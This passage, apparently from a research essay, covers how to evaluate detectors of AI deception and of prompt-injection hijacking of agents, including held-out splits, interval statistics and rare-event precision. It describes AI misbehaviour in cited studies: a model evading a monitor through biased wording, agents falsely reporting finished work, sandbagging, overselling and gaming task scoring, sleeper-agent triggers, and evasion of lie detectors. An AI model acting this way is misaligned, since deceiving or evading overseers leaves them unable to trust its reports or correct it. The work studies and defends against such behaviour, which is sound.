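The team trains the detector on 15 cells and tests it on one. It discards the other eight because each shares the test cell's behavior or model, and the detector should see neither in training. Repeating this for every cell takes 24 training runs. *A Systematic Analysis of Linguistic Features in AI-Generated English Text Detection* (2026) uses the same design for detectors of AI-written text. It pairs ten kinds of text with seven model families and holds out each of the 70 pairs in turn.

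With B behaviors and M models, each run of a crossed split trains on (B − 1)(M − 1) cells and discards B + M − 2. The team's crossed split trains on 63% of the cells, compared with 83% for leaving out only a behavior and 75% for leaving out only a model. If the team also chose settings by nested selection, each detector in the inner loop would train on only 4 × 2 = 8 cells.

A low crossed score could therefore come from the smaller training set rather than from the novelty of the behavior and model. To help separate these explanations, the team can score the same detector on the discarded cells, even though it can't train on them. In the table, the rest of the top row tests a new behavior on known models, and the rest of the first column tests known behaviors on a new model. Some transcripts set aside from the 15 training cells would give the score when both the behavior and the model are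 known. All four scores then come from one detector and one training set, so differences between them can't be due to the amount of training data. For this reason, *ColdDDI* (2026), a benchmark for predicting interactions between drugs, uses one training set for all its settings.

Some cells will be empty or nearly empty, because some models can't be made to show some behaviors. In *Rift*, one small model gave in to social pressure on only 1 of the 27 facts it knew, and another lied on 11 of 35 facts in the bluffing game. The team can leave an empty cell out of both training and testing, but it shouldn't fill the cell with another model's transcripts. Pahikkala and colleagues filled the unmeasured drug–protein pairs in one dataset with an average value for training, but scored only the measured pairs. They filled the gaps because their method needed a complete table.

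Empty cells can also bias the result. If some models refuse to lie and the team scores only those that comply, the results apply only to models that lie readily. It is worse if a behavior comes from only one model. If all the sandbagging transcripts come from model 4, leaving out model 4 also leaves out sandbagging, and no split can separate the effect of a new model from the effect of a new behavior. The team should collect every behavior from at least two models, even if that means fewer transcripts per cell.

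### Six behaviors are six observations

The grid gives 24 scores, but they cover only six behaviors and four models. Suppose the team averages each behavior's AUROC over the four models and gets 0.91, 0.88, 0.74, 0.69, 0.62 and 0.50. The mean is 0.72 and the standard deviation, s, is 0.16.

If the k = 6 behaviors are independent draws from a wider population, a 95% confidence interval for the population's mean AUROC is

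mean ± t × s/√k = 0.72 ± 2.57 × 0.16/√6

or about 0.56 to 0.89. The multiplier t comes from Student's t distribution with k − 1 = 5 degrees of freedom. It is larger than the familiar 1.96 because six scores give only a rough estimate of the spread.

The number of transcripts doesn't appear in the formula. More transcripts would make the AUROC estimate for each behavior more precise, but they wouldn't change how much the behaviors differ. If every AUROC already had a standard error of 0.01, a hundred times as many transcripts would narrow the interval by less than 1%. A confidence interval calculated as if thousands of transcripts were independent might run from 0.71 to 0.73, but it would apply only to new transcripts of the same six behaviors.

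The team cares more about the next behavior than about the average one. A prediction interval for a single new behavior has to allow for the spread between behaviors as well as the uncertainty in the mean:

mean ± t × s × √(1 + 1/k)

This interval runs from 0.29 to 1.16, but an AUROC can't exceed 1, so the effective upper limit is 1. The six scores are therefore compatible with a detector that works perfectly on the next behavior and with one that ranks honest transcripts well above lies. An interval for the next behavior on a single new model would be even wider.

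Collecting more behaviors narrows the confidence interval for the mean much more than it narrows the prediction interval. With 24 behaviors and the same spread, the confidence interval would narrow to 0.66 to 0.79, but the prediction interval would still start at 0.39. To narrow the prediction interval much further, the team needs a detector whose performance varies less between behaviors.

### Assumptions behind the intervals

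Both intervals assume that the behaviors are a fair sample of some population that includes the next behavior. This is the exchangeability premise again, and it can't be checked with a formula.

The prediction interval also assumes that the scores follow a normal distribution, which can't be exactly right for a measure that stops at 1. Medical researchers have the same problem when they combine AUROCs from several hospitals or clinics. In simulations, *Meta-analysis of prediction model performance across multiple studies* found that it helps to convert each AUROC a to its logit, log(a/(1 − a)), which has no upper or lower limit. If the team calculates the prediction interval on this scale and converts it back, it gets 0.20 to 0.97, which excludes impossible values but is still too wide to be reassuring.

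Another method assumes no particular distribution. If the six behaviors and the next one are exchangeable, the next score is equally likely to fall in any of the seven positions in the ranking. It has a 5/7 (71%) chance of landing between the lowest and highest scores so far, and a 1/7 chance of falling below 0.50. *Analytic methodology for demographic variation analyses* uses a version of this method for a survey of 22 countries. The team would need 39 behaviors for the range from lowest to highest to be a 95% prediction interval.

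The confidence interval has another weakness, which is that the six scores aren't independent. Any two of the leave-one-behavior-out detectors share four of their five training behaviors, and each behavior used to test one detector helps to train the other five. Bengio and Grandvalet (2004), in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, worked out what this does to the variance. With each behavior counted as one unit, their formula becomes

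variance of the mean = σ²/k + γ(k − 1)/k

Here σ² is the variance of one behavior's score and γ is the covariance between two behaviors' scores. The confidence interval above assumes that γ is zero. If the correlation between scores were 0.2, the interval should be about 1.6 times as wide, from 0.46 to 0.98.

The team can't correct for this by estimating γ from its scores. Bengio and Grandvalet proved that no estimate of the variance is unbiased for every distribution, because one run of cross-validation yields only one value of the mean. In their simulations, ignoring the dependence could introduce an error about as large as the variance.

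Overlap isn't always so harmful. *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance* (O'Connell and Speiser, 2026) proves that the leading term of the variance doesn't depend on the number of folds, even though more folds mean more overlap. But the result is for independent examples, and the smaller terms it leaves out may matter with only six behaviors. Overlap is less of a problem for the prediction interval, because anything that raises or lowers all the scores together should affect the next one too.

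The mean also describes a training procedure rather than one finished detector. *Cross-validation* (2021) finds that cross-validation estimates the average error over possible training sets better than it estimates the error of the particular models fitted during the run.

### Pooled, average and worst-group scores

The team could instead put all its held-out scores in one list and compute a single AUROC. This pooled AUROC also compares lies of one kind with honest transcripts of another. Suppose it has eight transcripts:

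| Group | Scores of lies | Scores of honest transcripts | AUROC within the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, 0.8 | 0.7, 0.6 | 1.00 |
| B | 0.4, 0.3 | 0.2, 0.1 | 1.00 |

The average AUROC is 1.00, but the pooled AUROC is 0.75 because the two lies in B score below the two honest transcripts in A, so 4 of the 16 pairs are ranked wrongly. Pooling can also make a detector look better than it is, for example when one model produced most of the lies and the detector is picking out that model's transcripts.

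The average, with each behavior weighted equally, is the natural estimate for a new behavior. The pooled score is closer to the performance the team will see if it applies one threshold to mixed traffic, provided that the test mixture resembles the real one. The worst-group score, 0.50 in the team's grid, shows whether the detector is useless on a known behavior, but it tends to be too low when the groups are small. If all six behaviors had a true AUROC of 0.72 and each measurement had a standard error of 0.05, the lowest of the six would average about 0.66 by chance alone. A new behavior could also score below the worst so far. The team should report all three summaries.

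A group with only lies or only honest transcripts has no AUROC, because AUROC compares the scores of one class with those of the other. Only 7 of David and colleagues' 29 held-out datasets had both classes, and one of their probes had an average AUROC of 0.844 on those seven but a pooled AUROC of 0.747. At a threshold fixed in advance, the team can still report recall for a group of lies and the false positive rate for a group of honest transcripts. To get an AUROC for a group of lies, collecting honest transcripts of the same task is better than borrowing them from another group, because with borrowed transcripts the detector could score well just by telling the groups apart.

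The eight transcripts also show that a threshold can fail on a held-out group even when the detector ranks that group's transcripts correctly. If the team trained on groups like A, it would set the threshold at about 0.75, which separates A perfectly but catches no lies in B. If it trained on groups like B and chose 0.25, it would flag every honest transcript in A. The held-out AUROC would be 1.00 in both cases, because the detector ranks every lie above every honest transcript within each group. The team should therefore report recall and the false positive rate for each held-out group as well as the AUROC.

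### When misbehavior is rare

Even a threshold that carries over perfectly can produce mostly false alarms. Precision is the share of alarms that are real. If a share π of cases are bad, then

precision = π × recall / [π × recall + (1 − π) × false positive rate]

Suppose 1 transcript in 10,000 is bad, and the detector has a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 1%. In a million transcripts, 100 are bad, and the detector flags 80 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. So 80 of the 10,079 flagged transcripts are bad, which is 0.8%.

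The detector might still be useful as a first filter, because a flagged transcript is about 80 times as likely to be bad as a random one. But for half the alarms to be correct at the same recall, the false positive rate would have to be about 1 in 12,500. To show with 95% confidence that it is that low, the team would need about 37,500 independent harmless transcripts with no false alarms. AUROC doesn't reflect this problem, because it doesn't depend on how common the bad cases are.

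### Detectors of hijacked agents

Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, studied all these problems in one setting. The detectors check traces of an agent's tool calls for signs that a prompt injection has taken over the agent.

They first audited eleven published evaluations of such detectors or related ones. In test sets with both classes, attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the set, and no evaluation varied that share. Only four reported a measure that doesn't depend on a threshold. Six had no test on a second benchmark or source, and the other five had only partial ones. One tested its detector against attackers who adapt to it.

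Abbasi and colleagues then trained five detectors on AgentDrift, a benchmark of 12,536 synthetic agent runs in five domains, such as banking and email. They also tested AlignmentCheck, a released prompt that asks a language model whether each action serves the user's request. It needs no training, and here it ran on Llama 3.3 70B. They tested everything on new AgentDrift runs, on whole domains left out of training, and on recorded runs from the AgentDojo benchmark:

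| What the detector reads | New AgentDrift runs | Left-out domains | AgentDojo | AgentDojo, if trained there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten features of behavior, such as the number of steps | 0.830 | 0.792 to 0.896 | 0.482 | 0.741 |
| Those features and which tools the agent used | 0.879 | 0.739 to 0.862 | 0.473 | 0.797 |
| Those features and the order of the tools | 0.936 | 0.639 to 0.736 | 0.513 | 0.840 |
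| Embeddings of each step's text | 0.998 | 0.904 to 0.959 | 0.481 | 0.956 |
| Word frequencies in the full text | 0.999 | 0.980 to 0.996 | 0.520 | 0.996 |
| The request and the agent's actions (AlignmentCheck) | 0.856 | 0.829 to 0.925 | 0.930 | Not trained |

The researchers set each trained detector's threshold to catch 80% of the attacks in its training data. If 2% of runs were attacks, the second detector in the table would have a precision of 7.6% despite its AUROC of 0.879, or about 12 false alarms for every attack it caught. Precision would rise to 11.7% if all the harmless runs were ordinary ones and fall to 3.9% if all were "hard negatives", harmless runs that are difficult to tell from attacks.

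Holding out tasks made no clear difference, because those tasks used familiar tools. Holding out a domain removed all its tools from training and reversed the ranking of the first three detectors, so the one that ignores tool names went from worst to best. To separate the effect of new tools from that of new domains, the researchers hid a growing share of the tool names in ordinary test runs. The detectors changed order when roughly half the tools were unfamiliar.

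The cause was an input that the detectors had never learned to use. The third detector, for example, represents every unfamiliar tool with a single "unknown" token that never appeared in training. When the researchers randomly replaced some tools with that token during training, the detector's AUROC with every tool name hidden rose from 0.674 to 0.794, and its performance on familiar tools didn't drop. In this case, a leave-one-group-out test exposed a fault that was fairly easy to repair. However, a similar test within AgentDojo didn't consistently reproduce the reversal between the first two detectors, so the reversal may depend on the benchmark.

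The embedding detector ranked runs well in every left-out domain, but the threshold chosen on the other domains didn't work well there. Recall fell to 34.5% in banking, and the false positive rate rose from 0.1% to 10.6% in the web domain. The researchers tried resetting thresholds with 200 unlabeled runs from the new domain, choosing the value that flagged the same share of runs as before. This can keep the number of alarms manageable, but it assumes that attacks are about as common as before. When attacks made up 2% of the new runs, the third detector's recall dropped to between 12% and 27%.

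Detectors trained on AgentDrift did not transfer to AgentDojo, where they all scored near chance, with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.52. The same designs scored between 0.74 and 0.996 when trained on other AgentDojo tasks, so AgentDojo does contain usable signals. The word-frequency detector had scored at least 0.98 on every left-out AgentDrift domain, apparently because it had learned the templates that generated AgentDrift, which all five domains share. AgentDojo also has a shortcut that detectors could learn, because five fixed attack phrases appear in 99.6% of its hijacked runs and in none of the benign ones.

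AlignmentCheck did transfer, with an AUROC of 0.930, though Meta, its developer, had evaluated it on AgentDojo and may have refined it there. If 2% of runs were attacks, its built-in decision rule would still have a precision of only about 10% on AgentDojo. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 in place of Llama, precision would be 32% on AgentDojo but 5% on AgentDrift.

AgentDojo differs from AgentDrift in its tools, its tasks, the models that produced the runs, how the attacks are constructed, and what counts as a successful hijack. The test therefore shows that the trained detectors fail when all of these change together, but not which change is responsible. Identifying the responsible change would require pairs of benchmarks that differ in only one of these respects.

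## Whether the held-out behaviors stand for the feared ones

Suppose the team improves its detector until it catches all six behaviors in the grid, each time without having trained on the one it is tested on. The team would like to conclude that the detector will also catch the misbehavior it fears most. That conclusion needs four premises:

1. The labels are right, so the transcripts marked as lies really contain lies.
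2. The held-out behaviors are of the same kind as the feared one.
3. Nobody collected them just because they were easy to produce.
4. The misbehaving system does not adapt to the detector.

Changing the split can't test any of these, because every split reuses the same transcripts and labels.

One agent might report unfinished work as finished because its training rewarded reports of success. Another might do so because it expects the user to believe the report and leave it running. Their transcripts could be identical, but only the second agent is engaged in strategic deception. Strategic deception most worries Smith, Chughtai and Nanda because a system that reasons about its overseers could also behave well whenever it expects a test.

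### Reflexive and strategic deception

Smith and colleagues argue that many deceptive behaviors may be reflexes, and they explain this with a scale from animal research. A stick insect deceives predators by its shape alone. A dog that whines at the door when it doesn't need to go out may have learned only that whining leads to the garden. A poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will think, and only this kind of deception counts as strategic.

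In one of Smith and colleagues' AI examples, a model summarizes loan applications for another copy of itself, which decides on them. Training rewarded the model for favoring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from disfavored countries more critically, which got past the monitor. It may have planned to hide the bias, or it may just have picked up a habit of harsh wording. Smith and colleagues suspect it was a habit, because the training task was so narrow, but the summaries alone aren't enough to tell.

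A better test changes something that would matter only if the behavior were strategic. If the dog keeps whining when its owner is plainly skeptical, habit is the likelier explanation. The team could tell its agent that the user is about to check the inbox. If the agent still claims to have deleted the emails, it is probably not reasoning about what the user will believe. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) also recommends varying incentives and oversight, but warns that standard benchmarks may not elicit strategic deception from models that can tell a test from real use.

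The same doubt applies to the sleeper agents that Anthropic's probe detected so well. Smith and colleagues ask whether such a model deceives anyone or only carries out a conditioned response to its trigger. If it is a conditioned response, the probe's success is evidence about detecting conditioned responses rather than deception.

### Role-play and changed beliefs

Models trained to be honest assistants have seldom lied by default, so researchers often put them in fictional scenarios. In one prompt from MASK, a public honesty benchmark, the model is a secret service agent guarding classified documents under the White House, and the President asks about a possible breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that the documents were secure, but it wrote the answer like a scene from a novel, describing the agent's rigid posture and steady voice. MASK's rule would count this answer as dishonest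 because it contradicts facts in the prompt. But the model may have been writing a lying character, as a novelist does, without trying to fool the reader.

Smith and colleagues also asked Gemini to guess the job of the person behind each prompt. It very often guessed a job in AI safety or AI engineering for MASK prompts, but rarely did for prompts from real users. So Gemini could recognize the scenarios as artificial when asked, though it may not have done so before then.

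Prompts can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini in a system prompt that it was Qwen, Alibaba's model, they had great difficulty getting it to drop the claim. Prompting it to *pretend* to be Qwen didn't have this effect. They conclude that telling Gemini it was Qwen probably changed its belief about its identity. "I am Qwen" would then be an honest mistake, but a researcher who compared it with Gemini's usual answer would label it a lie. Hopkins and colleagues relied on the same kind of comparison in the contradiction check they used to find candidate lies.

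Such changes may be uncommon for well-established facts. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures such as Darwin. They used a probe to score false claims that the figure would have accepted, such as that light travels through an ether. On a scale where typical false statements score 0 and typical true ones score 1, fine-tuning the model on a character's answers raised the scores of these claims by only 0.05, and prompting alone also changed little inside the model. Emergent misalignment, in which narrow training makes a model broadly malicious, raised the scores of false claims about historical evils by 0.28.

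These results don't contradict the Gemini example. A model is trained on a great deal of text about physics, but it can reasonably rely on a system prompt for which company made it. One limitation is that the claims came in the user's message, so the probe measured how the model represented statements it hadn't made itself.

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* avoids having to decide what a character believes. It counts a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as its default assistant, because users see the same falsehood whether or not the character believes it. The researchers collected true answers from the assistant and false ones from 15 characters, such as a flat-earther, then placed both after the same character's prompt. On Llama 3.3 70B, the AUROC of the "did you lie?" probe fell from 0.901 to 0.328. If a lie were instead defined as a statement the character disbelieves,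 every label would flip and the same scores would give an AUROC of 0.672, which is a modest pass rather than a bad failure.

Many datasets avoid judging beliefs at all and label each answer by whether the prompt asked for deception. *The Truth Was Never Gone* works out how often that label matches what the model did. If honest and deceptive instructions are equally common, the rate of agreement is

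½ × [(1 − d_honest) + d_deceptive]

where each d is the share of answers that are lies under that instruction. For example, a model that lies 5% of the time when told to be honest and 60% of the time when told to deceive gives labels that are right 77.5% of the time. A probe that detected only the instruction would still get a perfect score.

### Five ways around the label problem

Smith and colleagues consider five workarounds, all of which they find useful and none of which they think is enough.

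The simplest approach is to look for known falsehoods, which are statements the model believes are false, whatever its purpose in making them. Smith and colleagues grant that these are easier to elicit than strategic deception, and that a deceptive model must be able to tell such lies, so a developer could question it and check the replies. But a model can recite a trained falsehood by reflex, say it in character, or come to believe it because of the prompt, so the same three problems arise again.

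A lie-detection researcher who commented on Google DeepMind's online post about the paper was more optimistic, arguing that researchers can often measure whether a model believes a factual statement. Hollinsworth and colleagues took this approach with FIBS, their large dataset of falsehoods. Most of its lies contradict something established earlier in the transcript, so labeling them requires few assumptions about the model. This makes the labels much cleaner but leaves out true statements chosen to mislead.

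Labels can also come from the model's written reasoning. If a model writes that it intends to mislead the user, the label is hardly in doubt. Smith and colleagues accept this approach for current models, which struggle to carry out complicated deception without writing out the plan. But every deceptive example in the test would then contain a written plan. A detector could do well by recognizing these plans, and the test wouldn't show whether it catches deception that the model doesn't write down.

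Researchers can also train a known belief into a model organism. Smith and colleagues had hoped this would avoid the problem, but concluded that checking whether the training worked is as hard as checking any other belief. Cooney and colleagues offer a good partial answer by testing their models on unfamiliar tasks. If a hidden belief changes a model's French translation, the model has learned more than a memorized denial. On 94% of unfamiliar math questions, the models trained to sandbag on math reasoned about underperforming.

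They acknowledge a circularity, though, because proving that a model organism secretly believes something is itself a form of lie detection. Researchers can therefore use only organisms whose lies they can already detect in some setting. The test set can't include models whose lies nobody can detect, where a new detector would be most useful.

Studying deception "in the wild" means watching what models do in realistic tasks. An agent's actions can contradict its words, and such a contradiction is better evidence of what it believes than two conflicting statements. Smith and colleagues are optimistic about this research, but they expect natural behavior to have even more possible explanations than staged behavior. They also think current models may not deceive strategically in natural settings at all.

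Developers can hope that detectors trained on simple deception will also work on complex deception. Smith and colleagues grant that this kind of generalization has often worked in machine learning, noting for example that a direction computed from a single pair of prompts can steer a model's behavior reasonably well. They object only that no one can currently test whether a given detector works on strategic deception, and they don't predict that it will fail. A developer would need evidence that the detector works before responding to its alarm with something expensive, such as pausing a deployment.

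The FIBS probes make the hope more plausible, because they were trained mostly on simple conversations and still detected sabotage by agents. But those agents were instructed to pursue a hidden side task. Their behavior was complex but not clearly strategic, so the result doesn't resolve the objection.

### Lies that nobody asked for

Several 2026 tests use misbehavior that arises without an instruction, and their results conflict. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, Llama-3.1-70B gets a scenario, a true fact and a question about that fact. One version of the prompt tells the model to be honest or to deceive. The other only gives it an incentive to deceive, and another language model judges whether it did.

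| Trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed deception | Instructed deception | 1.000 |
| Instructed deception | Spontaneous deception | 0.918 |
| Spontaneous deception | Spontaneous deception | 0.981 |
| Spontaneous deception | Instructed deception | 0.999 |

The 0.918 is encouraging, but it comes from the token positions that worked best. Probes that also had to classify the type of deception did far worse. After training on instructed examples, they correctly classified only 16% of the spontaneous fabrications and 39% of the omissions.

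Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, got much worse results. In their scenarios, a user asks about a damaging fact in the system prompt. All but 122 of the 2,928 lies followed an added instruction to deceive. The probe's overall AUROC on Llama-3.3-70B was 0.98, but a probe that ranked every instructed lie correctly and guessed on the others would also score 0.98.

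The researchers therefore paired each uninstructed lie with a truthful answer to the same question. On the 70B model, a probe trained on the model's own answers scored the lie higher in 72% of pairs, and a probe trained on existing text did so in 53%. Guessing would give 50%. For instructed lies, the figures ranged from 90% to 100% across the 70B model and an 8B model. At the threshold in use, the detector flagged 2% of the uninstructed lies on the 70B model and 9% on the 8B model.

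They don't consider this strong evidence that the detector is broken, because the lies it missed are subtle. In one scenario, the system has let disguised explosives through its checkpoint, and a religious leader asks whether donation shipments are safe. The "deceptive" answer admits letting the explosives through in nearly the same words as the truthful one, so that label looks wrong. But other answers mislead by omission, euphemism or selective framing, which a careful deceiver would presumably prefer to an outright lie, so a detector that misses them has a serious gap. The other study may have had clearer lies, since it filtered its spontaneous responses before using them.

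Hollinsworth and Spies's team also tested the FIBS probes on uninstructed falsehoods, using 90 politically sensitive questions on which models developed in China are known to make false statements. Every probe had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on all but the smallest model. A judge rated each answer from 0 to 100 for falsehood, and the test used only answers rated above 90 or below 10, so the result applies to blatant cases. These answers may also be automatic responses learned in training rather than attempts to mislead a particular user.

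The closest match to the team's case is the probe that Zhang and colleagues built to detect false claims by agents under pressure. The test runs came from Gemini, but the probe read the activations of a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed those runs, so it couldn't have detected information present only in Gemini's activations. It picked up signs of deception that a second model could detect in the record, which may be enough for false work reports but not for a lie that leaves no trace there. Recall at a 2% false positive rate was 56.8% for false claims alone and 35.9% when the target also included concealment and equivocation.

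### Collecting what is easy to produce

All these collections favor lies that are easy to elicit and label. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* was meant to cover distortion as well as fabrication and omission, but the model produced too few spontaneous examples of it. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* kept only questions on which all three of its models clearly took the character's side. Cooney and colleagues dropped one model organism because it didn't lie consistently enough to supply training data.

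Each choice is reasonable, since a test needs clear labels, but together they fill the collection with frequent and obvious lies. The same choices shaped both the training kinds and the held-out kinds, but not the feared kind, so exchangeability fails. The test therefore probably makes the detector look better than it is.

The feared kind of deception may not exist yet. *Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are*, an essay on LessWrong, reports that current models oversell their work, claim to have finished too early and exploit flaws in how tasks are scored. When someone points this out, they act abashed but later do it again, whereas a person would typically become defensive or cover it up. The essay suggests that general deception may require agency, lasting private information and successful concealment over time. If so, collecting more lies from current models won't provide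 examples of it.

A system may also change in response to the detector, even without intending to. Developers might train a model against the detector's scores, or keep whichever version it flags least. *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025) reports that training against lie detectors can produce either honesty or evasion, depending on conditions such as how many lies the detector catches. Held-out transcripts recorded before such training are no evidence of how the detector will perform afterward.

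### What a failure shows

A detector that can't catch easy held-out lies probably can't catch hard ones either, so failure on easy lies seems informative even if success proves little.

Suppose the team thinks there is a 50% chance that its detector works on strategic lies. Suppose also that the detector has a 90% chance of passing the easy tests if it works on such lies, and a 60% chance if it doesn't. Passing would then raise the team's confidence that it works on strategic lies to 60%, while failing would lower it to 20%.

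The argument assumes that whatever catches strategic lies also catches simple ones. Smith and colleagues point out that this could be false, because reflexive and strategic lies may have little in common inside a model. For example, a judge that searches a model's reasoning for a plan to mislead someone would catch an insider trader that writes out its cover story, but it would miss the false explanations, in which the model never mentions the star. If such a detector passed the easy tests 50% of the time when it works on strategic lies and 60% of the time when it doesn't, failing them would raise the team's confidence that it works on strategic lies to 56%.

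This counterexample is much stronger for a judge than for a trained probe. A probe trained only on reflexive lies could not have learned from them a signal found only in strategic lies. If it fails on other reflexive lies, it most likely learned surface features, and the team should take the failure seriously. A judge prompted to look for planning may fail on reflexive lies only because they aren't the kind of lie its prompt describes.

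A detector can also score poorly because the labels are wrong. The FIBS probes had an AUROC of only 0.63 on one of eight model organisms, a math sandbagger. The researchers found evidence that the model doesn't necessarily believe it has the hidden goal when asked about it. Once the conversation included an example of the hidden behavior, the AUROC rose to 0.93. Following up a bad score this way is sensible, but a team that rechecks labels only after bad scores will correct the errors that lower its detector's score and miss those that raise it. It should check the labels for every held-out behavior in the same way, before it sees any scores.
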